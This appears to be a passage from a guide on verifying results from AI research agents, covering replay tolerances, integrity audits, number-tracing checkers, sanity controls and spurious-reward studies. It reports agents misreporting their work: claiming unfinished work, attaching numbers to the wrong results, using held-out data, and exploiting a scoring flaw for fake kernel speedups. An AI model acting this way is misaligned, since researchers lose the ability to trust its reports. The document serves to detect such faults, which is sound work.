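Where exact agreement isn't possible, the researcher has to measure how much faithful replays vary. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 setups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. One small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation across the setups of 9.15 percentage points on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 1.04 points on the larger MATH500. Those figures are for BF16, a common 16-bit number format. In 32-bit arithmetic, they fell to zero and 0.12 points.

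If the original run and the replay each vary with a standard deviation of *s*, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2 × *s*. About 95% of faithful replays should then fall within this distance of the original, if the variation is roughly bell-shaped:

tolerance = 2 × √2 × *s* ≈ 2.8*s*

This tolerance allows a difference of about 3 points for MATH500 in BF16 and 26 points for AIME'24. With a 26-point tolerance, many models other than the one in the report would pass the replay. To narrow it, the researcher can switch to 32-bit arithmetic or average several runs on each side. Averaging 16 independent runs per side cuts the tolerance to a quarter.

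The tolerance also has to be smaller than the effect of the fault it is meant to catch. The two optimizers in the example differ by 0.020 bits per byte. If the tolerance is 0.030, a run that silently used the old optimizer could pass as a replay of the new one. In that case, the printed optimizer name is better evidence than the score.

### How often agents' reports fail the check

The most direct measurement comes from *Into the Unknown*, released in October 2026. Ten scientists, most of them from US Department of Energy laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own published or recent papers. To their knowledge, nobody had published any of them. The topics include plasma physics, quantum computing and computational chemistry, and the experiments need only computers. About half the problems have no single score to improve. One is to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can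 tolerate before its output becomes useless.

Nine agents each wrote a paper on every problem, for a total of 135 submissions. Lee and colleagues gave the agents the original paper, code and data, detailed instructions, and the computing power the scientists thought necessary. They set no time limit and restarted an agent up to five times if it stopped early. Each agent had to submit its code and logs with each paper.

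The team graded submissions against two lists of questions. One covered the scientific demands of the particular problem. The other, the integrity rubric, covered faults that would make a submission untrustworthy regardless of its findings, such as numbers that can't be traced to a log. An AI system drafted both lists, and the scientists corrected them. The agents' instructions stated every condition. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then graded each submission four times, and a submission passed a question if it passed in at least three gradings.

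Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed the integrity rubric. Many failed for more than one reason:

| Reason for failing | Submissions |
|---|---|
| The paper and its code did not match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradicted the evidence | 85 |
| The paper claimed work that the agent had not completed | 68 |
| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions were misleading | 21 |
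| The paper misreported baseline results | 15 |
| The agent typed results into the code and presented them as computed | 2 |

The three most common reasons are all failures of this section's check. All 21 passes came from three agents: GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. None of the 21 also met the scientific standard. In 128 of the 135 submissions, required files or records, such as a timestamped plan or the training logs for each seed, were missing or inadequate, so even a patient reader would have struggled to confirm some claims.

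The integrity rubric had about 18 questions per submission, and a paper that failed any one of them failed overall. An agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each question would pass all 18 about 40% of the time. When Lee and colleagues lowered the pass mark to 90% of the questions, the number of passes rose from 21 to 31, but all of them still came from the same three agents. The other six agents failed between a third and a half of the questions on average, so the strict pass mark doesn't explain their results. The exact number of passes also depends on the AI judge, which was the same model as the best-scoring agent.

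In *RIDAR*, Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on other tasks. Their automated detector flagged at least one integrity violation in 299 of 300 agent runs, most often misreporting of the work done.

### Where the unsupported numbers came from

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) used the files that Lee and colleagues had released to test whether numbers that contradict the logs are invented. They first sorted the AI judge's verdicts by question. Submissions failed 52% of the questions about whether the paper matched its code and 38% of those about whether numbers could be traced, but only 1% of those about results typed into the code.

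The judge's explanations often describe reported work that is close to what the agent did but doesn't match it. One paper reported 400 passes through the training data, but the logs show 320. Another reported ten seeds when the agent had run nine. A third described a term in its model that the final simulation never applied.

The team then labeled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or other numbers that weren't results. The labelers found the right source for 158 of the remaining 211 and counted the other 53 as unsupported. They found no source for six of the unsupported numbers, while the other 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. The sample had a higher share of easily traced numbers than a typical paper, and after correcting for this, the team estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were misattributed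 in this way.

One paper credited its proposed method with a score of 0.9992 that came from the baseline. Another presented the result of a single seed as the average of three. A third reported an error of 0.045 that was actually a standard deviation from another experiment. A fourth reported a "multiplier" of 1.57, and the only match for that number was a log line recording that one step had taken 1.57 seconds.

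Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that agents mostly attach real numbers to the wrong result, but some of those numbers may have been invented. When they altered the last digits of reported numbers to make them wrong, about 88% of the altered values also appeared somewhere in the agent's files. An invented number would therefore often match something in the files by chance, and the labelers could have counted it as misattributed. A chance match is a likely explanation for the 1.57 seconds, but an unlikely one for a baseline's score that appears under the new method's name. The labels also record only where a value occurs, not why the agent used it, though crediting a new method with the baseline's score misleads the reader whether or not anyone intended it.

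### Why finding a number in the files isn't enough

Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that an automatic test that searches the agent's files for each reported number accepts 87% to 95% of unsupported numbers. Most of those numbers are real values taken from the wrong place, so they are in the files by definition. Research agents also save so many values that a made-up number can match one by chance. If a folder contains 5,000 numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, a made-up number in that range with three decimal places has a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰) of matching at least one.

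Some careful projects still rely partly on such searches. For *Lost in the bf16 Cast*, the researchers compared the key results with their evidence files but only checked that the other numbers appeared in an internal manuscript. They acknowledge that finding a number there does not establish its context, and they reviewed context separately.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that uses the context. It collects the words around a number in the paper, or the row label, column header and caption if the number is in a table. It then finds every matching value in the result files, allowing for rounding, and collects the words attached to each one, such as the column header and the name of the file. It ignores large dumps of raw data, because a reported average rarely comes from them. For each match, it computes a score:

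context score = shared words ÷ (√all distinct words × √words around the claim)

Suppose nine words surround a number in the paper, five are attached to a value in a file, and four appear in both. There are ten distinct words, so the score is 4 ÷ (√10 × √9), or 0.42, which is above the checker's minimum of 0.12.

The checker also compares the number with ten decoys, which are nearby values that the paper did not report, such as 0.8747 and 0.8751 for 0.8749. It gives each decoy a context score in the same way and certifies the reported number only if that number scores higher than all ten. Without this test, a false value might pass because it happened to lie near a plausible label.

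One paper gave 0.8749 as the entropy of half a chain of particles. The checker found 0.87487 in a result file under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". This match scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, so the checker certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 values in the files. The best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker did not certify the number, and the human labelers agreed that it had the wrong source.

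Across the labeled sample, 78 of the 85 numbers the checker certified were traceable, a precision of 92%. On submissions the team had set aside until the rules were final, 27 of 29 certified numbers were traceable. Most of this precision comes from the context score, which achieves the same precision without decoys and certifies more numbers. The decoys protect against invented values, reducing the share of deliberately false numbers that the checker certifies from 19% to 1.3%. Certification is evidence only of where a number came from, and a traceable number can still come from a badly designed experiment.

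The checker achieves its precision by certifying only 23% of the numbers in the set-aside sample. It can miss a correct source when a sentence contains several results and too many unrelated words, or when neighboring values in a large table have nearly identical labels. Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 57% of the uncertified numbers in that sample were traceable. At these rates, in a paper with 100 results, the checker would certify about 23 and leave 77, of which about 44 would have a proper source. Treating all 77 as false would therefore wrongly reject more numbers than the 33 or so it correctly caught. A person or another method still has to check the numbers marked "not verified".

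A language model can do some of that inspection. Given the same excerpts as the human labelers, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 95% of the traceable numbers but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted seven of the unsupported ones. In a test on 129 results, both methods accepted 52 numbers, of which 51 were traceable.

Low coverage also makes agents hard to compare. Across the 99 submissions the team checked, the checker certified an average of 76% of the numbers from GPT-6 Astra and 63% from GPT-5.6 Sol, but 8% to 17% from each of the other seven agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues think this gap reflects how traceable the agents' numbers are, because in the labeled sample the checker found about half of the traceable numbers both for Sol and for the other agents together. But if the checker's precision on Astra's numbers is near 92%, it must be finding at least 70% of Astra's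 traceable numbers, about twice its average rate. So part of the gap probably comes from how clearly the agents label their files.

Clear labels would help human readers too. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that agents save results under descriptive names and have a program copy them into the paper, as many of the agents already did for some values. This prevents retyping errors, but a program that mistakenly reads the baseline's entry will put the baseline's score in the new method's row every time it runs.

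## Testing whether a result makes sense

A run can match its report in every detail and still produce a meaningless score, for example when validation text has leaked into the training data. A researcher can catch such a fault with a sanity test, a quick test whose outcome is predictable if the experiment is working properly. A model trained on randomly shuffled labels, for instance, should do no better than guessing on new data. If it does better, either the experiment has a fault or the prediction was wrong. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because faulty experiments often pass too. A model that barely learns because its learning rate is a thousand times too small will also do no better than guessing.

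### Results beyond a known limit

Some sanity checks need only arithmetic. Ehud Reiter's *Do a sanity check on your experiments* (2025) mentions that around 10% of MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions for language models, was wrong. If those errors are all in the answer key, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 90%. A score of 99% would then suggest that the model had access to the answer key.

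Hardware also limits which results are plausible. In February 2025, Sakana AI, a Japanese startup, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system of language models that writes kernels, which are small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a GPU. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quoted the company's claim that some kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than those in PyTorch, the standard software for training models. A Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found the results were bogus. Hackster's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* reproduced a statement in which Sakana said the AI had exploited a memory flaw in the scoring program, so some kernels were never tested for correct output. The company apologized and promised a revised paper.

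A limit test can catch some claims like this before anyone reads the code. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to a widely used set of kernel-writing tasks, explains how to compute the limit. A GPU has to do the arithmetic and move the data, and it can do both at once, so the slower of the two sets the minimum:

minimum time = the larger of (operations ÷ peak speed) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

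Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers takes 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion, operations. NVIDIA's H100 processor can do at most about 990 trillion per second in a common 16-bit format, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Reading both matrices and writing the result moves about 96 megabytes, which takes at least 0.029 milliseconds. The larger figure, 0.138 milliseconds, is the minimum time for the whole multiplication. If PyTorch takes 0.2 milliseconds, a kernel that does all the work can be at most 1.45 times as fast, and a claim of 100 times must be wrong.

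In September 2025, Sakana published its corrected paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The system achieved an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, but the average fell to 1.49 times without the tasks that had loopholes. Some kernels that exploited the loopholes had shown fake speedups of 50 to 120 times.

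Most faults don't produce physically impossible results. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) checked whether agent-written kernels for 59 KernelBench problems ran faster than the hardware allowed. The test seldom flagged a kernel, because most kernels that skipped part of the work were still slower than that limit. On average, the limit left room for a 7.46-fold speedup over PyTorch, so a fake fivefold speedup could pass. The team also had a language model compare each kernel with a description of its intended work, and a separate program rejected kernels that only called PyTorch's own functions. Without these filters, the average speedup in one setup would have been 5.34-fold instead of 2.85-fold.

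### Positive controls

A positive control is a case where a known effect should appear. If it doesn't, the experiment probably can't detect the effect the researcher is looking for.

The most direct positive control is to reproduce a published result before changing anything. If a paper reports 80% for a method and an agent's version scores 40%, a comparison with a new method means little until someone explains the gap. Agents don't always stop when they find such a gap. In one study, researchers gave four research ideas to a system of agents that used Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code. In one case, the system went on to test a hypothesis even though its baseline performed 95% below established benchmarks.

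Another known result needs no training at all. An untrained language model has no reason to prefer any token, so it should give each token in a vocabulary of size *V* a probability of about 1/*V*. Its loss, the average cost of its predictions, should then be close to

−log₂(1/*V*) = log₂ *V*

An untrained language model should start with about the same loss as a uniform guess over its vocabulary, which is 13 bits per token for a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. (Many programs use natural logarithms, which give 9.01.) If the loss starts at 40 bits, the initial weights are probably too large, so the model assigns high probability to tokens that are mostly wrong. If it starts at 6 bits, the model's input may include the token it is supposed to predict.

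Researchers can also train a model repeatedly on one small batch, say 16 examples. A model with millions of weights should memorize them, so its loss should approach zero. If it doesn't, the inputs may be blank, or the updates may never reach the weights. This test takes a minute or two, but it can't find wrong labels, because a model can memorize those as well.

Positive controls matter most when an experiment finds nothing. In the shadow evaluations, the agent that ruled out any alarm signal after a few tries could first have corrupted the data so badly that any reasonable alarm should go off. If none had, that would have pointed to a fault in the test. But an experiment that detects a very large effect may still miss a small one, so a better control is to add effects of several known sizes to find the smallest one the experiment can detect.

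### Negative controls

A negative control is a case where no effect should appear. Suppose a program uses blood tests to predict which of two equally common diseases a patient has, and gets 75% right on new patients. The researcher shuffles the diagnoses among the patients and repeats the whole experiment. Accuracy should fall to about 50%. With 100 test patients, the standard deviation from guessing alone is 5 percentage points, so 56% would be unremarkable. An accuracy of 70% would almost certainly mean that the program is getting information about the answers that it shouldn't have.

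The researcher has to shuffle the diagnoses before any step that uses them. Suppose there are 5,000 measurements for each patient, and the program keeps the 20 that best match the diagnoses of all patients, including those it will later use for testing. Some measurements will match by chance, and they will also match the test patients, because those patients' diagnoses helped to select them. If the researcher shuffles all the diagnoses before this selection, accuracy will stay above 50%, which shows that information about the test patients has leaked into the program. The researcher would miss the leak by shuffling only the training diagnoses after the selection, because accuracy would then fall to 50%.

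Companies that test changes to their websites use a negative control called an A/A test, in which two groups of users see the same page. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi et al., 2012) drew attention to its importance. At the usual 5% threshold, about 5% of A/A tests should show a significant difference by chance. If 20% do, the analysis is producing too many false positives. The equivalent in a research loop is to submit unchanged code as if it were a new idea. Scores vary between seeds, so the loop will sometimes keep the unchanged code, and how often it does shows how easily a useless change is accepted.

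### What agents find in shuffled data

In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) built negative and positive controls for agents that analyze data. They used 11 datasets from published research, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether soccer players with dark skin get more red cards than players with light skin. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex analyzed each dataset and answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

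For the negative control, the team shuffled each column of the data independently. This keeps the values in each column but destroys the relationships between columns, so an agent should find no evidence for a yes answer.

The team also made five changes that leave the information in the data intact and shouldn't affect an experienced analyst:

- adding columns that have nothing to do with the question
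- replacing the column names with generic ones, such as "feature1"
- shuffling the column names, while leaving the values and the written descriptions alone
- opening the question with a strong belief that the answer is yes
- opening it with a strong belief that the answer is no

The shuffled names are the hardest of these to call harmless, because an analyst who trusts a wrong name will study the wrong variable. In a separate analysis, they also tended to change the agent's conclusions the most.

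The team applied each change 20 times to the real data and 20 times to the shuffled data, which made 200 runs per dataset. It then used two checks. In the Yes check, the average answer on the real data has to be above 50 by more than chance would explain. In the Overlap check, the answers on real data have to differ from those on shuffled data. The team drew a smooth curve for each set of answers, with an area of 1 under it, and measured the area the two curves share:

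overlap = ∫ min(*f*ᵣₑₐₗ(*x*), *f*ₛₕᵤ(*x*)) d*x*

Here *f*ᵣₑₐₗ and *f*ₛₕᵤ are the curves for the real and the shuffled data. An overlap of 0 means the agent's answers on the real data never match its answers on the shuffled data, and an overlap of 1 means the two sets of answers look the same. A dataset passes if its overlap is below 0.2.

Nobody knows the true answers to most of the real questions, so Rewolinski and colleagues first tried the checks on data with a signal of known strength. They fitted a simple linear model to each dataset, took its predictions as the signal, and added random noise to make a new outcome. If the signal should explain a share *s* of the variation in the outcome, the noise needs this variance:

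noise variance = signal variance × (1 − *s*) ÷ *s*

The noise has nine times the variance of the signal when *s* is 10%, and 99 times when *s* is 1%. The team ran the agent 25 times per dataset at each of three signal levels, 0%, 1% and 10%. With no signal, all 11 datasets failed both checks, as they should. As the signal grew, the answers generally became more positive and overlapped less with those on shuffled data. In two datasets, the answers became less positive because the signal contradicted the claim in the question.

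The results on the real datasets were mixed:

| Question | Average answer, real data | Average answer, shuffled data | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking teachers get better ratings? | 69.9 | 7.2 | 0.00 | Both |
| Do humans lose more teeth during life than other primates? | 93.9 | 26.5 | 0.02 | Both |
| Do dark-skinned soccer players get more red cards? | 64.3 | 23.2 | 0.05 | Both |
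| Do age, sex and help affect how well chimpanzees crack nuts? | 70.0 | 30.4 | 0.07 | Both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 53.5 | 29.8 | 0.10 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 55.8 | 17.3 | 0.28 | Yes check only |
| Do group size and location decide contests between capuchin groups? | 29.9 | 24.5 | 0.54 | Neither |
| Do people take hurricanes with feminine names less seriously? | 27.6 | 21.1 | 0.55 | Neither |
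| Does a simplified page layout help dyslexic readers read faster? | 21.4 | 24.6 | 0.68 | Neither |
| Do people with children have fewer affairs? | 20.5 | 30.5 | 0.75 | Neither |
| Does children's reliance on the majority vary with culture and age? | 34.5 | 31.9 | 0.84 | Neither |

For every dataset, the agent answered yes in at least one run on the real data, so someone who ran it only once could have gotten a yes to any of the 11 questions. Six of those answers would have lacked support. But for five of those six questions, the agent's average answer was no, so a typical run would not have misled anyone.

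The schools dataset is more troubling because the agent's answers varied widely and some resembled those it gave on noise, although it leaned towards yes on average. Whether a dataset passes depends on the overlap threshold. At 0.3, the schools dataset would pass, and at 0.1, the mortgage dataset would fail with its overlap of 0.102. The Yes check also gets easier to pass as the number of runs grows, because it measures how precisely the team knows the agent's average answer. With enough runs, an average of 51 would pass, although it would be almost no evidence about mortgages or schools.

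Rewolinski and colleagues also read cases where the agent answered yes on shuffled data, and found two main mistakes. Sometimes the agent misread p-values. Two tests on the question about affairs found no evidence of a link, with p-values of 0.78 and 0.87, yet the agent answered 80. Other times it ran several tests and relied on the most favorable one. It answered 60 on the chimpanzee question because sex had a p-value of 0.012 in one model, although age, help and every factor in a second model showed no evidence of a link.

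Asking an agent how stable its conclusion is would take less compute than running it 200 times. The team had a second agent read each analysis and estimate how many of 100 reasonable reanalyses would give a more positive answer. On real data, the correlation between these estimates and the other runs' results was 0.34, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On shuffled data, which had no real effect to find, it was only 0.18, so the estimates were less useful there.

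Repeated runs need not take much compute, though. For eight of the 11 datasets, five to ten runs usually gave the same verdict as the full set. The schools dataset needed about 50 runs before even half of the samples agreed with the full set, and the mortgage dataset needed about 100.

Human analysts also disagreed on the soccer question. When 29 teams of researchers studied it some years earlier, 76% of their reports amounted to a yes, compared with 86% of the agent's runs. The study is also limited because the agent's training data may have included these well-known datasets, and because it tested mainly one agent and used mostly one negative control, data with no signal. Under a stricter control, which compared the real data with data containing a 1% signal, the soccer and mortgage datasets no longer passed. An agent can therefore distinguish a relationship from noise without showing that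 the relationship is large enough to matter.

### The random rewards that raised math scores

A negative control can also change how we interpret a successful experiment. Much recent progress in mathematical reasoning comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A language model writes several answers to a problem, a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. When scores rise, the natural explanation is that the model learned from the rewards which reasoning was correct.

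In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this by replacing the rewards with less and less informative ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model from Alibaba that scored 49.4% on the MATH-500 problems before this training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
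| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: a coin toss decided | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

The coin toss is the negative control. It contains no information about mathematics, yet it produced a gain almost three quarters as large as the gain from correct rewards. If the gains add up, at most 7.7 of the 29.1 points gained with correct rewards came from information about which answers were right.

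An improvement from random rewards could easily come from a bug, so the team ran further controls. When the chance of a reward was zero, all answers received the same reward, so the algorithm had nothing to learn from and, as expected, the score did not change. Chances of 0.1%, 30%, 50% and 70% all eventually raised the score. Random rewards did little for most models outside the Qwen family, including Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute's OLMo, and sometimes made them worse.

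The team found part of the explanation in how the Qwen model solves problems. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. Answers with code were right 61% of the time, and answers without it 28%. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%. Making the model start its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training, while the same sentence lowered a Llama model's score by almost 22 points.

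Random rewards can have a consistent effect because of a safety limit in the training algorithm, GRPO. GRPO pushes the probability of an answer's tokens up when the answer's reward is above its group's average, and down when it is below. With random rewards these pushes should cancel out, but GRPO ignores further pushes in the same direction once a token's probability has changed by more than a set proportion, typically 20%. A token that starts at 10% reaches this limit at 12%, and from then on only downward pushes count. For a token that starts at 90%, the limit would be 108%, which it can't reach, so upward pushes always count. Training therefore tends to favor what the model was already likely to write. When Shao and colleagues removed the limit, scores rose in some runs and fell in others, apparently by chance. The first version of their paper left the exact mechanism to future work,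 but the February 2026 revision gives this bias as the explanation.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, reproduced the gains on MATH-500 but attributed them to leaked test problems. They gave the Qwen model the first 60% of each problem, and it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. It also answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly. For a Llama model, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. The Qwen model's completion rate fell to zero on problems published after its release.

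The team then generated random arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance on them, random rewards produced no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made the model worse. Wu and colleagues concluded that random rewards had helped the model recall answers it had memorized. The leak is well established, but the arithmetic test doesn't prove that memory caused the earlier gains from random rewards. Long calculations differ from competition problems, and a habit of writing code might help more with one than the other.

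The starting score may also have been too low. Wu and colleagues found that the Qwen model did much better without the chat format people usually test it in, and that much of the apparent gain only brought it up to that level. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post by the original study's team, reported that an irrelevant prompt raised the score by 19.4% without training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model prompted with a few worked examples.

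Researchers have not settled the question. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) says the limit in GRPO mainly changes how widely a model spreads its guesses, and doesn't treat it as a source of useful information. *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026), a review, lists three competing explanations: the bias in GRPO, leaked problems, and the strength of the model, since some models outside the Qwen family have also improved. It calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, limits and models.

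Whichever explanation is right, a rise on MATH-500 in a Qwen model is poor evidence that a new reward taught it mathematics. Shao and colleagues tried two published training methods on other models and found that the large gains seen on Qwen often disappeared. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends random rewards as a routine control. With that control, a new method has to beat the score from random rewards, which may be well above the score before training.

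*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes using random rewards to find out what a model can already do, on the view that they can make existing abilities easier to use. One experiment trained an OLMo model on strings of random tokens, with and without an instruction to solve a math problem, and the outcomes differed sharply. The instruction contains information even when the problem and the reward are both meaningless. Researchers who design a negative control therefore have to check that they have removed every source of the effect.

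### Reading the data and the outputs

Controls can find only the faults that someone thought to test for. Reiter recommends also looking at some of the data, the model's outputs and the evaluation results by eye, and says an hour or two of this will reveal many problems. One of his students was considering a research competition, read some of its training data and found that much of it made no sense. Another student showed him a simple model with 100% accuracy on a difficult task, and Reiter thought test data had probably leaked. In a project to reproduce earlier experiments, he and his colleagues noticed that two systems had identical scores. The cause was a bug in the code that prepared their outputs for evaluation. All five papers in that project had a bug, a reporting error or a similar problem.

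The number of examples a person should read depends on how common the fault is. If it affects 5% of outputs, a random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one faulty output (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). If it affects 1%, the chance is only 39%. Reading the highest- and lowest-scoring outputs also helps, since faults often produce extreme scores.

At an hour each, inspecting all 700 of Karpathy's experiments would take a person more than four months of full-time work, while inspecting the 20 changes his agent kept would take half a week. Inspecting only what the loop keeps is therefore much more practical, though it misses good ideas that the loop rejected because of a bug.

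Agents could do more of the reading, but they have to recognize strange results. The system that ignored its failing baseline also reported success when its prediction error was exactly zero, and when its rewards were only placeholders. On a real task, an error of exactly zero almost always means that the program compared the answers with themselves or with nothing. That system used 2025 models on only four ideas. Newer agents can do better, at least when told to check. In the shadow evaluations, the main agents caught results that their subagents had invented.

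### What a pass is worth

Suppose that 20% of an agent's results hide a bug, and that a sanity test catches 70% of the bugs but also raises a false alarm on 5% of the sound results. Out of 1,000 results, 200 have a bug. The test catches 140 of them and misses 60. Of the 800 sound results, it flags 40 and passes 760. So 820 results pass, and 60 of them, or about 7%, still have a bug. In general, for a share *b* of results with bugs, a detection rate *d* and a false alarm rate *f*:

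bugs among passes = *b*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*b*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)]

| Situation | Bugs among passes | Bugs among failures |
|---|---|---|
| 20% have bugs, test catches 70%, 5% false alarms | 7% | 78% |
| The same, but 50% have bugs | 24% | 93% |
| 20% have bugs, test catches 5%, no false alarms | 19% | 100% |
| 20% have bugs, two independent tests that each catch 70%, with 5% false alarms each | 2% | 70% |

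The second row is closer to what a person sees after a research loop has selected the best scores, because bugs that raise the score are more common among those results. The third row resembles a check against a hardware limit. A kernel that exceeds the limit is almost certainly faulty, but staying within it adds little reason to trust the kernel.

A second test brings the share of remaining bugs down to about 2% if it tends to find different bugs. If both tests find the same 140 bugs, the share stays at about 7%. Someone who has shuffled the labels should therefore read some outputs or reproduce a known result next, because a second shuffle would add little.

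These percentages are illustrations. A laboratory can measure its detection rate by putting known bugs into copies of sound experiments and counting how many its tests catch, although bugs that people think to insert may be easier to catch than other bugs.

### When a surprising result is true

Sanity tests depend on what researchers expect, so they may flag discoveries more often than other sound results. A false alarm rate of 5% can hide this problem. If 10 of 800 sound results are real breakthroughs, a test with that rate would flag 40 of the 800, and those 40 could include eight of the breakthroughs. A research loop that automatically discards flagged results would then lose most of the breakthroughs it was built to find.

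Twyman's law, named after the media researcher Tony Twyman, is a reason to be suspicious of striking results: "Any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong." Ron Kohavi, who worked on online experiments at Microsoft and Airbnb, writes in *When Not to Trust a Published A/B Test* that he often cited the law when colleagues presented extreme results. He estimates that they then found a problem that invalidated the result in about nine cases out of ten. His estimate comes from memory and covers website tests, where large effects are rare.

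Kohavi's *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* gives an example from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Across thousands of experiments, changes in the number of visits per user had a standard deviation of about 0.25%. A 2% improvement is therefore eight standard deviations from zero. If the effects followed a bell curve exactly, fewer than one in a quadrillion would be that large. Extreme values are more common among real effects than in a bell curve, but if one experiment in a thousand has a bug that could produce a 2% improvement, a bug is still a far more likely explanation than a real effect.

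The law describes how often surprising results are wrong, which is a reason to check them closely but a poor reason to discard them. Suppose that 24 of the 1,000 results are extreme, of which 20 come from bugs and four are real. Rejecting all 24 would lose four discoveries, while accepting them all would mean that 83% of the accepted results are wrong. Inspecting the 24 takes much less work than inspecting all 1,000, and it probably finds the most valuable results in the search.

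Kohavi (2022) recommends stronger statistical evidence for surprising results, including repeating the experiment and combining the results. This guards against chance findings, but a bug can affect every repetition, so surprising results also need controls that could reveal a bug. Unexpectedly bad results need these controls too, because an agent may otherwise abandon a good idea after one bad score that it never checked.

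When a result beats a theoretical limit, the assumptions behind the limit should be checked too. The minimum of 0.138 milliseconds for multiplying two matrices assumes the standard method, which takes 2*N*³ operations. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that replaces eight multiplications of smaller matrices with seven. Using it once cuts the arithmetic by nearly an eighth and lowers the limit to about 0.121 milliseconds. A kernel that finishes in 0.13 milliseconds might therefore be a real advance, and someone should read its code. A time of 0.002 milliseconds is so far below both limits that the kernel must have skipped the work.

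## Comparing like with like

Suppose the new optimizer really ran and 0.980 bits per byte is a plausible score. The claim that it beats the old optimizer still depends on the old optimizer's score of 1.000. In a like-for-like comparison, the arms differ only in the factor the researcher wants to judge. If they differ in anything else, that difference may be what caused the gap, even if both scores are accurate and repeatable.

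| What should match | A mismatch that would favor the new optimizer |
|---|---|
| Tuning effort | The agent tried 30 learning rates for the new optimizer and one for the old |
| Compute or time | The old optimizer shared its GPU with another job |
| Data | The new optimizer trained on a cleaner copy of the text |
| Starting model | The new optimizer started from partly trained weights |
| Prompts and answer parsing | In a test with questions, the scoring program recognizes only the answer format that the new arm uses |
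| Number of seeds | The old optimizer's score is one unlucky run, and the new one's is an average of five |
| Freedom to pick the best run | The report gives the new optimizer's best run and the old one's average |

An agent asked to make a new method work will spend most of its runs on that method, so the baseline can end up badly tuned even if no one is trying to mislead.

### Why identical settings can be unfair

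Giving both arms the same settings can make a comparison unfair, because a learning rate that suits one optimizer may be far too low for another. Google's tuning guide, *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, therefore sorts settings by their role in the experiment. Scientific settings are the ones whose effect the researcher wants to measure. Nuisance settings need separate tuning in each arm for the comparison to be fair. Fixed settings stay the same in every arm, so the conclusion may not hold for other values of them.

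The same setting can play any of these roles. If the question is whether adding layers improves a model, the number of layers is a scientific setting and the learning rate is a nuisance setting. The activation function, a simple formula applied inside each layer, can be fixed if earlier experiments showed that the best choice doesn't depend on the number of layers. It becomes a scientific setting if the question is which activation function to use.

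In the optimizer example, the optimizer is scientific, the learning rate is a nuisance setting, and the model size and the five-minute limit are fixed. These made-up scores show what happens when the agent tries four learning rates with each optimizer:

| Learning rate | Old optimizer | New optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (the old default) | 1.000 | 0.980 |
| 0.002 | 0.984 | **0.976** |
| 0.004 | **0.971** | 0.990 |
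| 0.008 | 0.978 | 1.040 |

At the old default, the new optimizer wins by 0.020. If the agent tunes only the new optimizer, that lead grows to 0.024. When the agent tunes both, the old optimizer wins by 0.005. The first two comparisons mostly measure how poor the old default was.

Google also recommends checking whether the best value lies at the edge of the range tried. If the agent had stopped at 0.002, the old optimizer's best score would have been 0.984, and the new one would still have seemed better. But the old optimizer was still improving at 0.002, so the agent would have needed to try higher values.

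Tuning everything is seldom possible. With 27 runs per arm, an agent can try 27 values of one setting, but only three values of each if it tries every combination of three settings. Google therefore suggests holding fixed the settings that interact least with the scientific one, and warns that tuning too many nuisance settings can leave each arm poorly tuned. The learning rate is usually a bad setting to hold fixed, because the values that work well for two optimizers can differ by several orders of magnitude.

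### Optimizer speedups under equal tuning

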